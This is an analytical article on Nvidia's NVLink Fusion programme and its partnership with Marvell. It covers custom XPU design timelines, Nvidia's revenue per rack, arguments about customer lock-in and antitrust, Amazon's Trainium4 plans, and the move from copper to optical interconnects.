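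Marvell has since moved its switch plans further towards Ethernet. It will now concentrate on Ethernet-based products, including a version of UALink that runs over Ethernet, according to *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026). An Ethernet switch could not simply replace an NVLink switch, because the XPU's chiplet sends data in NVLink's format.

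Retimers are more plausible. A retimer takes in a weakened electrical signal and sends out a clean copy, so a copper link can be longer. Marvell already sells retimers and copper cables with signal-cleaning chips in their ends, and it expected combined revenue from the two to more than double in fiscal 2027. Scale-up links are also still mainly copper. At the Computex trade show in June, Marvell said they are 2.5 to 7 metres long, according to ServeTheHome's *Marvell Computex 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026).

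Astera Labs, known for its retimers, is a precedent for such a role. It describes itself as a lead partner for scale-up connectivity in NVLink Fusion (Astera Labs, 2026), and when it joined in 2025, it promised to add NVLink products to its range. Marvell could do the same without competing with Nvidia's switches, though it has not announced an NVLink retimer.

Marvell could also supply a chiplet of its own. Nvidia provides the standard one, so Marvell would usually fit that into the package and build the matching port on the compute die. But Marvell has its own SerDes and technology for joining dies, so it might combine an NVLink port with other functions in a larger chiplet if Nvidia allowed it. Murphy's description of Marvell as "uniquely providing the bridge" between custom chips and Nvidia's could hint at such a chiplet, or it could be salesmanship, since MediaTek and Alchip also offer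 to connect custom chips to NVLink.

Finally, the phrase could refer to optical parts that carry NVLink traffic over glass fibre. These would fit Marvell's business well. But the GB300 rack uses only copper for NVLink, so customers would need optical parts mainly for larger systems.

Retimers and cables therefore seem the most likely products in the near term, followed by optical parts. Marvell may also have chosen a broad phrase because it had not yet decided which products to supply.

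### From design to installed rack

If a hyperscaler hired Marvell in April 2026, just after the announcement, to help design an XPU with an NVLink port, volume production would start around April 2028. This estimate is based on Murphy's statement in May that new custom chips typically take about two years to develop before they bring in revenue. The time spent on each stage varies, so the months given here are only illustrative.

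During the first few months, the hyperscaler decides which models the XPU should run best, how much memory it needs, and whether to pair it with Nvidia's Vera CPU or a CPU of its own. It also chooses an NVLink generation. Nvidia plans to release a new one every year, so an XPU built for the generation on sale in April 2026 could be two generations behind when it ships. If Nvidia keeps the UCIe side of the separate chiplet compatible, the hyperscaler could adopt a newer chiplet late in the project without redesigning its compute die.

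For most of the next year, the hyperscaler's engineers work on the processing units while Marvell designs the memory connections, the UCIe port and the package. Neither company has to design a rack. Nvidia says a hyperscaler that does everything itself, including the networks, trays, power supply and cooling, can spend billions of dollars and several years on it. Nvidia benefits from making this option look expensive, but a rack does contain a very large number of parts from dozens of suppliers, and one late component can delay the rest.

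The hyperscaler can build the data centre in the meantime. XPU racks and Nvidia's GPU racks can share the same floor space, power and cooling, so the hyperscaler can install GPUs first and add XPUs when they are ready. Vince Hu, who runs MediaTek's data centre business, considers this the main value of NVLink Fusion. If the XPU is late or disappointing, the hyperscaler can fill the remaining space with more GPUs, which would also benefit Nvidia.

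In about month 15, Marvell sends the finished design to a foundry, and the first samples come back a few months later. Engineers then check that the compute die works, that it exchanges data correctly with the NVLink chiplet, and that the XPU's driver works with NCCL. A serious fault can require a corrected version of the chip, which takes several more months.

Manufacturers then assemble the trays and racks, partly on production lines built for Nvidia's own systems. Jack Luoh of Quanta, a Taiwanese server maker, says that assembly of Nvidia's latest GPU racks is almost fully automated and that most of the investment can also be used for XPU racks. Nvidia supplies tests for the trays and for the NVLink connections across the rack. The hyperscaler can then install the racks and connect them to its scale-out network.

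An order of 7,200 XPUs would fill 100 racks. If the hyperscaler copied the GB300 rack's layout and took everything Nvidia offers, it would also need at least 7,200 NVLink chiplets, 3,600 Vera CPUs, 900 NVLink switch trays and roughly 7,200 network cards. If it used its own CPUs and network adapters, as Amazon plans to, it would still need Nvidia's chiplets and switches.

On this timetable, an XPU begun because of the March 2026 deal would not be in a data centre before 2028, so we can't judge whether the partnership is working from the lack of one in December 2026. A project that began when Marvell first offered NVLink Fusion, in May 2025, could reach production around May 2027.

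## The case that the partnership gives chip buyers more choice

Nvidia and Marvell say they formed the partnership because buyers of AI chips want to combine several kinds. No single chip is best at every job, so hyperscalers want custom XPUs as well as standard GPUs. NVLink Fusion lets them put their own chips in Nvidia's racks, so they avoid most of the cost and delay of developing racks themselves.

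Neither chief executive has made this case in full, but each has made parts of it. Huang started from inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. He said in the joint press release on 31 March that "token generation demand is surging" (a token is a word or part of a word). On the May results call, Murphy promised hyperscalers "complete flexibility" in combining custom and standard chips, and said this would create new business for both companies.

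Huang joined Murphy on stage at Computex in June. According to ServeTheHome's live notes, he said that cloud companies can use NVLink Fusion to pair their own chips with Nvidia's hardware in one data centre, and added that he was also happy for them to buy only from Nvidia. Murphy called Marvell "the Switzerland of the industry" because it works with everybody.

The appearance was also a sales pitch. Huang introduced Marvell as the next trillion-dollar company when it was worth roughly a quarter of that, and Nvidia, as a shareholder, stood to gain if investors believed him. ServeTheHome's reporter thought the appearance sounded more like an investment presentation than a technical keynote. The argument is still worth considering because its starting point is sound.

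### Why hyperscalers want more than one kind of chip

A language model answers a request in two stages, as Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). During prefill, the chips can fetch each weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens, so speed depends mostly on how fast they do arithmetic. During decode, they have to fetch the weights again for each new token, so speed depends mostly on how fast they can read from memory.

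Amazon's new Ergo model shows how large the difference can be. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the chips must read 27.5 gigabytes per token:

- At 400 tokens per second: 400 × 27.5 gigabytes = 11 terabytes per second
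- At 2,200 tokens per second: 2,200 × 27.5 gigabytes = 60.5 terabytes per second

This is a rough estimate for a single user, and it leaves out techniques that let a model produce several tokens each time it reads the weights. Ergo's actual speeds are 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and a peak of 2,200 when Amazon adds a second chip that handles decode and keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast on-chip memory. Amazon calls the combination Trainium3SR.

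Nvidia has come to much the same conclusion. It now sells LPUs, which also rely on SRAM, alongside its GPUs. The LPU came from the startup Groq. A JPMorgan analyst said on the May call that Marvell had helped design Groq's first LPU, and Murphy did not dispute it, according to Benzinga's transcript.

So hyperscalers have good reason to use several kinds of chip, but they don't need NVLink to do it. In Amazon's system, Trainium chips process the prompt and pass the work to the SRAM chips over EFA, Amazon's own scale-out network, while its Graviton CPUs run the software tools that AI agents use. *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report by 智东西 on Amazon's December conference, describes this system. A scale-out network can be fast enough because the chips hand over the processed prompt only once per answer, whereas chips that split a layer's computation between them exchange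 partial sums in every layer.

Hyperscalers therefore largely had Murphy's "complete flexibility" already. The better argument for NVLink Fusion is that it makes XPU racks easier to build.

### What Nvidia and Marvell gain

Nvidia gains sales in racks that would otherwise contain none of its products, but a hyperscaler that finds XPUs easier to install may buy fewer GPUs. Suppose a hyperscaler plans 70 racks of GPUs and 30 of XPUs, and Nvidia earns $1 million on each GPU rack, $150,000 on each XPU rack that uses NVLink Fusion, and nothing on an XPU rack that doesn't. These figures are invented because Nvidia has not published its prices.

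- Without NVLink Fusion: 70 × $1 million = $70 million
- With it, and the same mix of racks: $70 million + 30 × $150,000 = $74.5 million
- With it, if ten racks switch from GPUs to XPUs: $60 million + 40 × $150,000 = $66 million

Nvidia gains on these numbers if no more than five racks switch. The programme makes sense for Nvidia if hyperscalers would build most of their XPU racks anyway.

There is good evidence that Amazon, at least, would keep making XPUs without Nvidia's help. It built its huge Trainium2 cluster in Indiana before it announced any plan to use NVLink. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 now delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on a benchmark called InferenceX. That comparison favours Trainium3 somewhat, because the GB300 is no longer Nvidia's best product. Amazon's own cloud chief, Matt Garman, says servers with the newer Vera Rubin chips are two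 and a half times as fast at inference. Xie and colleagues also report that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to outside customers in 2027, so Nvidia could lose racks in other companies' data centres too.

Marvell's gain is easier to see. Customers can't use many of its chips until they have racks to put them in, so a late rack is likely to delay Marvell's orders too. A customer that has never built a rack for its own accelerator may hesitate to commission the chip at all, and Marvell can now offer it a rack design that Nvidia's customers already use.

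The partnership also lets Marvell offer NVLink Fusion, which Broadcom can't. Broadcom, AMD and Intel have all stayed out of it, according to TechRadar's *'The inference inflection has arrived'*. MediaTek and Alchip have joined, so Marvell has no such advantage over them. Murphy said in May that Marvell was betting on several standards and would "follow our customers", as one would expect if the aim is to widen their choice.

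### What Amazon has said about Trainium4

Amazon is the clearest test of the argument because it designs its own accelerators, CPUs and network cards and also buys Nvidia's GPUs in large numbers. At its re:Invent conference four months before the Marvell deal, Amazon said it planned to connect Trainium4 to NVLink and promised infrastructure that "supports both GPU and Trainium servers".

The Letter Two's *AWS Makes Trainium3 and Trainium3 UltraServers Generally Available* (2025) took this to mean that a single server could hold both GPUs and Trainium chips, but Amazon described only separate servers for each in a common type of rack. The article also noted that Amazon had given no date for Trainium4. Nvidia presented Trainium4 as the first of several generations the two companies would work on together, so Amazon seemed to be planning more than an experiment.

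The evidence that Amazon also wants UALink is less direct. Amazon did not mention UALink in its Trainium4 announcement, and the plan outsiders have described is for Trainium3. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Amazon "has decided to not decide" and would use three scale-up switches in turn during that chip's life. It would start with a 160-lane PCIe-based switch, because that was available soonest, then move to a 320-lane version, and finally to a larger UALink switch for the best performance.

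Amazon plans to replace its switches twice within one generation of chip, so it probably doesn't intend to depend on NVLink alone in the next. If Trainium4 can use both NVLink and UALink, Amazon could make the suppliers compete for its business. But UALink has since become a weaker alternative, because Marvell has cancelled its native UALink switches.

Trainium4 is still not in use. On 1 December 2026, Garman said he expected the first Trainium4 UltraServers, Amazon's large multi-chip systems, to reach production in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Amazon now expects Trainium4 to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance at 4-bit precision and five times its memory bandwidth, up from targets of at least six times and four times a year earlier.

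In his published remarks about the chip, Garman did not say which network will connect it. Later in the conference, according to 智东西, Amazon described the scale-up network as NeuronLink, its own technology, with twice the bandwidth of Trainium3's and up to 1,152 chips in one system. When Nvidia announced the Trainium4 plan, it said NVLink Fusion could connect 72 custom chips, one-sixteenth as many.

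One possible explanation is that Amazon is developing two versions of the system, a very large one with its own network and a smaller one for Nvidia's racks. Amazon may instead have postponed NVLink to a later version or generation, or it may be using the NeuronLink name for a network that includes some of Nvidia's parts. Nvidia's roadmap also reaches 1,152 chips, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since 1,152 is eight times the size of Amazon's existing 144-chip system. Two versions would fit the companies' case best, because Amazon would be choosing between NVLink and its own link for the same chip. A postponement would suggest that NVLink Fusion was less useful to Amazon than Nvidia had hoped.

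Amazon's GPU purchases give it a practical reason to keep the NVLink version. Garman said Amazon would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, enough to fill almost 28,000 72-GPU racks. A Trainium rack that fits the same space as an Nvidia rack could save Amazon a lot of planning, even if the Trainium chips never exchange data directly with the GPUs.

### Choosing a chip is not the same as choosing a link

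NVLink Fusion lets buyers choose their chips but not who supplies the link between them. A hyperscaler can pick from several design houses for its XPU, and its choice of CPUs is growing because Arm joined the programme in November 2025 and lets its licensees build CPUs that connect to NVLink. But the NVLink switches still come from Nvidia. TechRadar concluded that Nvidia had drawn an important chip designer into a system where Nvidia "controls the interconnect standard".

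Supporters of the deal can reasonably argue that an extra option doesn't hurt buyers who are free to ignore it. Before May 2025, the owner of an XPU could hardly use NVLink. Now it can, and it can still choose Ethernet, UALink or its own link.

That reply works for one buyer at one moment, but is less convincing for the whole market over several years. Companies will only develop UALink or Ethernet switches for scale-up networks if they expect enough customers. If many XPU owners choose NVLink because it is ready first, rival suppliers may stop developing these switches, leaving later buyers with fewer options than they would have had without NVLink Fusion. Marvell's retreat from native UALink switches shows that such options can disappear, though NVLink Fusion may have had nothing to do with it.

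Amazon is also an unusually favourable example. It already makes its own scale-up switch, NeuronSwitch, and sells systems that use it, so it could drop NVLink and use its own switch instead. A company designing its first XPU has no such network. It would save the most by using Nvidia's rack, but would also find it hardest to do without Nvidia later.

The cost per chip of leaving NVLink also depends on how many chips a company buys. If redesigning an XPU and its racks for another link cost an illustrative $300 million, a company that plans to build 100,000 XPUs would pay $3,000 per chip to leave. Nvidia could therefore raise the price of its parts by almost that much per chip before leaving became cheaper. For a company that plans to build a million, leaving would cost $300 per chip. A year's delay would raise both figures, and a replacement chiplet that worked with the existing compute die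 would lower them.

The companies' case therefore depends on the claim that a buyer that has built its XPU around NVLink can move to another link at a reasonable cost. Neither company has backed this claim with figures.

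## The case that it keeps custom chips dependent on Nvidia

Nvidia may want leaving NVLink to be expensive. On the day of the announcement, Tom's Hardware wrote that the deal ensures Marvell's XPUs stay "compatible with, and dependent on" Nvidia's infrastructure. Burke (2026) took a similar view two days later in a note for Futurum, *Will NVIDIA Investment Accelerate Marvell's XPU Growth?* He thought Nvidia wanted to control the link and the software that connect different chips, even if some of the chips came from other companies.

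On this reading, Nvidia gives up some GPU sales, many of which it would have lost anyway. In return, XPU racks that use NVLink need Nvidia's parts in every generation.

Burke also argued that Marvell's "18 XPU sockets" put pressure on Nvidia to keep control. That overstates the threat, because at least nine of the 18 are not accelerators.

### The rule that every system needs an Nvidia part

NVLink Fusion is usually said to require at least one Nvidia product in every system, which can be a CPU, a GPU or a switch. This version of the rule comes from Tom's Hardware's *Alchip responds to report that Nvidia is reportedly keeping prized NVLink tech* (2025). Nvidia's product page and technical posts don't state it, and the restrictions have loosened since the programme began.

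When NVLink Fusion launched in May 2025, customers could use a custom CPU or a custom accelerator, but not both, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion*. The article considered this a licensing restriction, since the CPU plays no part in running the main NVLink network. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* also found only two approved uses. It presumed that customers would also have to take Nvidia's network cards, Ethernet switches and management software, but said this was unclear. Nvidia's Dion Harris told CRN that the two configurations were "a starting point".

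Nvidia dropped its restriction on combining a custom CPU with a custom XPU within about three months. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, it said customers could use both, according to mashdigi's *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products*. In December Nvidia wrote that customers could use "as little or much of the platform as they want". Amazon's plan to put Trainium4 beside its own CPUs would have broken the original rule.

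XPUs on NVLink still need Nvidia's chiplets and switches, so Nvidia hardly needs a contract to make customers use its parts. This may also make the remaining requirement harder to negotiate away. Nvidia could allow custom CPUs by changing its terms, but a customer that wanted another company's NVLink switch would first need Nvidia to license the design.

### Who controls NVLink

Nvidia controls the specification. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia was supplying a finished chiplet rather than licensing NVLink 5 for other companies to build themselves. TechRadar, citing TechPowerUp, reported that Nvidia also keeps control of the communication controllers, the physical layer (the circuits that send and receive signals) and the licensing of NVLink switches. Nvidia therefore decides when each new version comes out and what it can do, and XPU designers have to plan around those decisions.

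IBM's experience shows that a partner with access to one generation of NVLink isn't guaranteed the next. IBM built NVLink ports into its Power9 CPUs, which worked with Nvidia's GPUs in two US government supercomputers, Summit and Sierra. The companies then failed to agree on how to work together on the next machines, and AMD won those contracts. IBM left NVLink out of Power10, although The Next Platform was certain that IBM could have included it. It isn't clear which company was more responsible.

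Control of the software is more divided. Customers write the software for their own XPUs, and they can read and adapt NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, because it is open source. But Nvidia's fabric management software configures the links and sets the routes between chips, according to the company's 2025 slides.

That software was the subject of a dispute in June 2025. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, quoted a source at Alchip as saying that customers might struggle to deploy their chips if Nvidia denied them access to some layers of NVLink. Alchip then told Tom's Hardware that it "wholeheartedly supports NVLink Fusion", but did not address the specific claim. Neither statement is very good evidence, because the source was anonymous and Alchip needs Nvidia's cooperation. Nvidia says customers get the same access to NVLink's capabilities as it does, which could be true even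 if Nvidia alone controls the software that sets up the links.

Customers may soon depend on Nvidia for memory too. In a standard design, the memory controller, which manages reads and writes, sits on the XPU's compute die. NVHBM, which Nvidia announced in August 2026, instead puts a controller designed by Nvidia in the base of the memory stack. Nvidia says this cuts the memory's power consumption by 15%. Several memory makers will sell NVHBM, so customers won't depend on a single manufacturer. But a compute die designed without a memory controller would need a redesign to use standard memory. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, will be the first to work with Nvidia on NVHBM.

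### What Nvidia would earn from each kind of rack

The prices in this example are assumptions. The quantities follow the GB300 layout, with one network card for each accelerator. The example leaves out cables, software, scale-out switches and any licence fee.

| Part and assumed price | Nvidia GPU rack | XPU rack with every Nvidia option | XPU rack with only Nvidia's chiplets and switches | XPU rack with no Nvidia parts |
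|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs at $40,000 | $2,880,000 | – | – | – |
| 72 NVLink chiplets at $1,000 | – | $72,000 | $72,000 | – |
| 36 CPUs at $5,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | – | – |
| 9 NVLink switch trays at $30,000 | $270,000 | $270,000 | $270,000 | – |
| 72 network cards at $2,000 | $144,000 | $144,000 | – | – |
| **Nvidia's revenue** | **$3,474,000** | **$666,000** | **$342,000** | **$0** |

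Nvidia would receive about 19% as much from the XPU rack with every option as from its own GPU rack. That figure would fall to about 10% if the XPU rack included only Nvidia's chiplets and switches. Doubling the assumed prices of the chiplets and switch trays would raise the 10% to about 18%.

If a customer replaced one GPU rack with an XPU rack of the cheaper kind, Nvidia would lose $3,132,000 in revenue. To make that up, it would have to sell chiplets and switches for more than nine XPU racks that would otherwise have contained none of its products ($3,132,000 ÷ $342,000 = 9.2). For racks with every option, it would need a little over four. Revenue from parts is therefore a poor reason for Nvidia to encourage customers to switch from GPUs to XPUs.

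Tom's Hardware and Burke's interpretation makes more sense if Nvidia is thinking about later purchases. If a customer switched back to GPUs, perhaps because its next XPU was late, each rack it switched would be worth another $3.1 million to Nvidia at these prices.

### Who had joined by April 2026

Most of the companies that had joined NVLink Fusion when Nvidia invested in Marvell were suppliers, rather than buyers of AI chips:

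| Company | Joined | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip | May 2025 | Help customers design XPUs |
| Astera Labs | May 2025 | Makes connectivity chips |
| Synopsys, Cadence | May 2025 | Supply circuit designs and design services |
| Fujitsu, Qualcomm | May 2025 | Design CPUs to work with Nvidia's GPUs |
| Intel | By October 2025 | Can build CPUs to work with Nvidia's GPUs |
| Samsung Foundry | October 2025 | Designs and manufactures custom chips |
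| Arm | November 2025 | Lets its licensees add NVLink to their CPUs |
| Amazon Web Services | December 2025 | Plans to connect Trainium4 |

Nvidia has since invested $3.5 billion in MediaTek, another of these companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek*. In September 2026, Nvidia published a list of partners that also included d-Matrix, the CPU designer SiFive, the design house GUC, and the optical companies Ayar Labs and Lightmatter. Qualcomm was no longer on the list, and Nvidia did not explain why.

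The CPU makers' chips mostly go into systems with Nvidia's GPUs, so their participation is weak evidence that Nvidia is giving up accelerator sales. When Qualcomm joined, the analyst site xpu.pub expected Qualcomm's CPUs to end up "tightening Nvidia's grasp on AI acceleration". By April 2026, Amazon was the only company in the table that had said it would connect its own accelerator.

Broadcom and AMD had been missing from NVLink Fusion since its launch, as Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches NVLink Fusion to connect any CPU with its GPU* (2025) noted. Nvidia chooses its partners, and it is not public whether Broadcom turned down an invitation or never received one. Google, Microsoft and Meta were not on Nvidia's September list either, so Amazon is the only one of the four major hyperscalers to have joined.

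Tom's Hardware also wrongly counted Intel among the absentees on 31 March, and TechRadar repeated the error. Intel and Nvidia had agreed in September 2025 to connect their processors through NVLink, with Intel building CPUs for Nvidia's data centre systems. A month later, Nvidia presented Intel as part of the NVLink Fusion programme and said Intel could build compatible CPUs, according to TrendForce. Nvidia's September 2026 list also includes Intel.

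The mistake may have come from assuming that a company could not support both NVLink Fusion and UALink. Intel backs UALink but also joined Nvidia's programme, and Marvell was developing UALink switches when Nvidia invested in it. Intel's membership also weakens the idea that all of Nvidia's rivals are resisting it, though Intel joined as a maker of CPUs, not accelerators.

### Replies to the dependence argument

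Some customers say they want what NVLink Fusion offers. CC Lee, a hardware manager at Annapurna Labs, said in an Nvidia post that Nvidia's proven rack design would save time and give Amazon access to several suppliers. Sid Sheth, the chief executive of d-Matrix, called NVLink Fusion a faster and less risky way to deploy his company's chips. Nvidia published both comments, presumably to help sell the programme. Still, Amazon has the engineers and money to build its own racks, so it would have little reason to use Nvidia's if they saved it nothing.

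Lee was praising the rack and its suppliers, not the link. Nvidia bases its case for the link on experience, having sold NVLink since 2016 and NVLink switches since 2018. In a post it updated in December 2025, Nvidia exaggerated by calling NVLink the only rack-scale network of its kind in production. Amazon made its 144-chip Trainium3 systems generally available that same month.

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026) is a more independent assessment, in which the analysts Dave Vellante and Bob Laliberte interviewed Nvidia's networking chief, Gilad Shainer. They judged Nvidia "materially ahead" because it designs its chips, networks, software and racks to work together, but thought this integration gave customers good reason to worry about dependence. Nvidia responded that its Spectrum-X products use standard Ethernet and can run several companies' network operating systems.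 Vellante and Laliberte thought this response had substance but did not settle the matter. It also concerns only the scale-out network, where customers can buy Ethernet switches from other companies, but they can't buy NVLink switches from anyone else.

Tom's Hardware's claim about "custom XPUs designed by Marvell" is also too broad. As far as the companies have disclosed, the partnership lets Marvell offer NVLink to its customers but doesn't require them to use it. An XPU that Marvell designs with an Ethernet link would be no more dependent on Nvidia than before the deal.

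Nvidia's defenders can also point out that buyers can't use an open standard until someone sells working switches for it. In June 2025, Tom's Hardware expected UALink products to start gaining traction only in late 2026 or 2027. A hyperscaler that needed a scale-up network before then had to choose among existing products, even if it disliked Nvidia's control.

Nvidia may have opened NVLink partly to keep UALink, a rival open standard, from catching on. Analysts quoted by DigiTimes suspected that NVLink Fusion was meant to make UALink less appealing before its products arrived. The timing fits, although the idea of licensing NVLink is older than UALink. The Next Platform wrote that Jensen Huang had planned to license NVLink through Arm when Nvidia was trying to buy Arm between 2020 and 2022. Nvidia also began offering NVLink-C2C to other chip designers in 2022, but three years later nobody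 had publicly announced a chip that used it. UALink may therefore have pushed Nvidia to make a better offer, in which case the open standard has already helped buyers a little.

### What competition authorities have said

No competition authority appears to have commented publicly on NVLink Fusion or on Nvidia's investment in Marvell. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reports that the US Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while a years-long investigation of the company's broader practices continues. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* also reports concerns about pressure on customers.

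The department is also examining whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid an antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. The Marvell investment raises a similar question, because Nvidia bought shares that fit an exemption from advance notification. But Nvidia holds only a small stake in Marvell and has no vote on its directors, so the department would have less reason to worry about the investment.

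If an authority looked at NVLink Fusion, it would probably start with tying, which means making customers buy one product to get another. US law can forbid this when the company has market power in the product customers want. The original rule looked more like tying than the current one does, since it made XPU owners take an Nvidia CPU that they didn't technically need. Nvidia has not said whether legal risk played a part in dropping that rule. It could argue that the chiplet and switches are parts of NVLink rather than separate products. US courts also rarely force a company to share its own technology with competitors.

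Nvidia could find it harder to defend offering scarce GPUs sooner, or at lower prices, to hyperscalers that also used NVLink in their XPU racks. Hyperscalers might feel unable to refuse such an offer. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, and the contracts that would show whether it has are private.

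## The case that optical connections were the main prize

Nvidia may have invested in Marvell mainly for its optical technology. NVLink has so far run over copper, whose reach shrinks as the link gets faster, and Nvidia now plans scale-up networks too large for one rack. Those networks will need very large numbers of optical parts, and Marvell already earns more from such parts than from custom chips.

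### Why copper runs out

A copper cable carries data as rapid changes in voltage. Engineers call each pair of wires that carries one stream of data a lane. When the voltage changes faster, the metal and its insulation absorb more of the signal, so a cable that works at one speed may be too long at twice that speed. The Ethernet standards, which the engineering body IEEE writes, show the trend for copper cables with no electronics in them:

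| Data rate per lane | Reach the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 5 metres |
| 50 gigabits per second | 3 metres |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 metres |
| 200 gigabits per second | 1 metre |

A well-made cable can do somewhat better. Nvidia's GB200 rack carries 200 gigabits per second per lane over more than 5,000 copper cables. Copper works at that speed because the switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, roughly a metre from the farthest GPUs.

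Retimers and cables with signal-cleaning chips can extend copper's reach to several metres, but they use some power and add some delay. They may not help for much longer. TechSpot's *GlobalFoundries and Marvell are scaling up silicon photonics efforts* (2026) puts copper's practical limit at 400 gigabits per second per lane, only twice the rate in the GB200 rack.

Distances are also growing. Nvidia's roadmap extends to systems of 1,152 chips, which would fill eight racks even with 144 chips in each. At 60 centimetres per rack, the row would be 4.8 metres long. A cable between the two ends also has to run up out of one rack and down into the other, so it might measure 8 or 9 metres. Slower lanes would reach farther, but each chip would need many more of them. An XPU that sends 14.4 terabits per second, as NVLink 6 allows, needs 72 lanes at 200 gigabits per second or 288 lanes at 50.

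Nvidia still has good reasons to use copper wherever it can. Copper cables are cheap and rarely fail. When Huang introduced the GB200 rack in March 2024, he said optical links would have added about 20 kilowatts to a rack that used 120. How soon Nvidia needs optical NVLink therefore depends on how soon its customers want scale-up networks that span several racks.

### How an optical link works

An optical link turns an electrical signal into light, sends the light through glass fibre, and turns it back into an electrical signal at the other end. Fibre absorbs so little light that sending a signal 100 metres is hardly more difficult than sending it 10.

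A laser produces a steady beam of light. Silicon is very bad at emitting light, so manufacturers usually make the laser from another material, indium phosphide. A modulator then varies the beam's brightness to represent the data. The processor's electrical signal is too weak to operate the modulator, so a chip called a driver strengthens it first.

At the other end of the fibre, a photodetector converts the light into a tiny electric current. A transimpedance amplifier (TIA) turns that current into a voltage that other circuits can use. The DSP then cleans up the signal and recovers the data.

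Most fast optical links use four levels of brightness, so each pulse carries two bits. Lumentum and Marvell demonstrated a link at 225 billion pulses per second, or 450 gigabits per second on one lane (Lumentum, 2025). Marvell supplied the electronics, and Lumentum supplied a laser and modulator made as a single piece of indium phosphide.

Silicon photonics replaces some of these parts, especially the modulator, with ones that a chip factory can make on silicon. Marvell works with three designs of modulator:

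- A Mach–Zehnder modulator splits the beam in two and delays one half, so that the halves reinforce or cancel each other when they meet again.
- An electro-absorption modulator absorbs more light when the driver applies a voltage.
- A micro-ring modulator sends light of one wavelength around a ring about a hundredth of a millimetre across. A voltage changes which wavelength the ring catches.

Micro-rings take up the least space and use little power, but the wavelength they respond to changes with temperature, which is a problem next to a processor that gives off a kilowatt or more of heat.

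### Where to put the optics

Most data centres use plug-in modules, which slot into the edge of a switch or server. The electrical signal must cross the circuit board to reach them, and this short stretch of copper weakens it so much that the module needs a DSP, which uses a lot of power. Near-packaged optics move the optical parts onto the board next to the processor or switch chip, while co-packaged optics move them into the same package as the chip.

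| | Plug-in module | Near-packaged optics | Co-packaged optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for 1.6 terabits per second | About 30 watts | Usually somewhere in between | About 9 watts |
| Repair | A technician swaps the module | A technician opens the box and replaces the optical part | The owner may have to replace the whole chip package |
| Maturity | In mass production for many years | Early | In Nvidia's scale-out switches, but new to scale-up networks |

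The figures of 30 and 9 watts come from Nvidia, which sells co-packaged switches and so has a reason to make plug-in modules look wasteful. They work out at about 19 picojoules per bit for the plug-in module and 6 for co-packaged optics. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule, and one watt per terabit per second is the same as one picojoule per bit.)

If every NVLink connection in a 72-chip rack used optics, each chip's traffic would need them at both the chip's end and the switch's end:

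- GB200 rack, plug-in modules: 72 × 7.2 terabits per second ÷ 1.6 = 324 modules at each end, and 648 × 30 watts = 19.4 kilowatts
- NVLink 6 rack, plug-in modules: twice as many, or 38.9 kilowatts
- NVLink 6 rack, co-packaged optics: 1,296 × 9 watts = 11.7 kilowatts

The GB200 result is very close to Huang's figure of 20 kilowatts. The NVLink 6 results show why plug-in modules are a poor fit for scale-up networks, even though they suit scale-out networks, where each chip sends far less data.

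The main argument against co-packaging is that it makes repairs harder. If 1% of the 1,296 optical connections in that rack failed each year, the owner would have about 13 faults to fix. Swapping 13 plug-in modules is routine, but replacing 13 processors or switch chips would be very expensive. Nvidia reduces this risk in its own switches by putting the lasers, which tend to fail first, in separate, replaceable modules.

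Co-packaging also threatens Marvell's existing business. Every conventional plug-in module contains a DSP, Marvell's central optical product, but some co-packaged designs don't use one. Marvell could lose DSP sales if co-packaged switches replaced plug-in modules in scale-out networks. In scale-up networks it has much less to lose, because optics there would mostly replace copper.

### What Marvell had to offer

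Marvell was already an Nvidia supplier. On the May results call, Murphy said Marvell had "long been a key supplier of DSPs, TIAs and drivers", according to Benzinga's transcript. He expected sales of TIAs and drivers alone to exceed an annual rate of $1 billion within a few quarters. He did not say how much of those sales came from Nvidia.

Marvell has also shipped more than a million silicon photonics modules over the past decade, and Murphy said they had run for more than 15 billion hours in total. That averages about 15,000 hours per module, or 20 months, so most are probably fairly recent. The record is good evidence that Marvell can make silicon photonics reliably and in volume. But the modules link separate data centres and plug into the edge of a box, so they provide little evidence of how well the same technology would survive inside a processor's package.

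For that job, Marvell has developed what it calls a light engine, a block of optical parts that handles 6.4 terabits per second and can be near-packaged or co-packaged. Three light engines could carry all the data an XPU sends over NVLink 6. Murphy said several large customers were working with Marvell on the engine, but he did not name them.

Marvell had also bought Celestial AI for $3.25 billion up front, including $1 billion in cash. Celestial's Photonic Fabric chiplet carries 16 terabits per second in each direction, according to Converge Digest's *Marvell Industry Analyst Day*. A single chiplet could therefore handle an XPU's NVLink 6 traffic, and it doesn't need a DSP. It can carry Ethernet or a company's proprietary protocol, but neither Marvell nor Nvidia has said it will carry NVLink.

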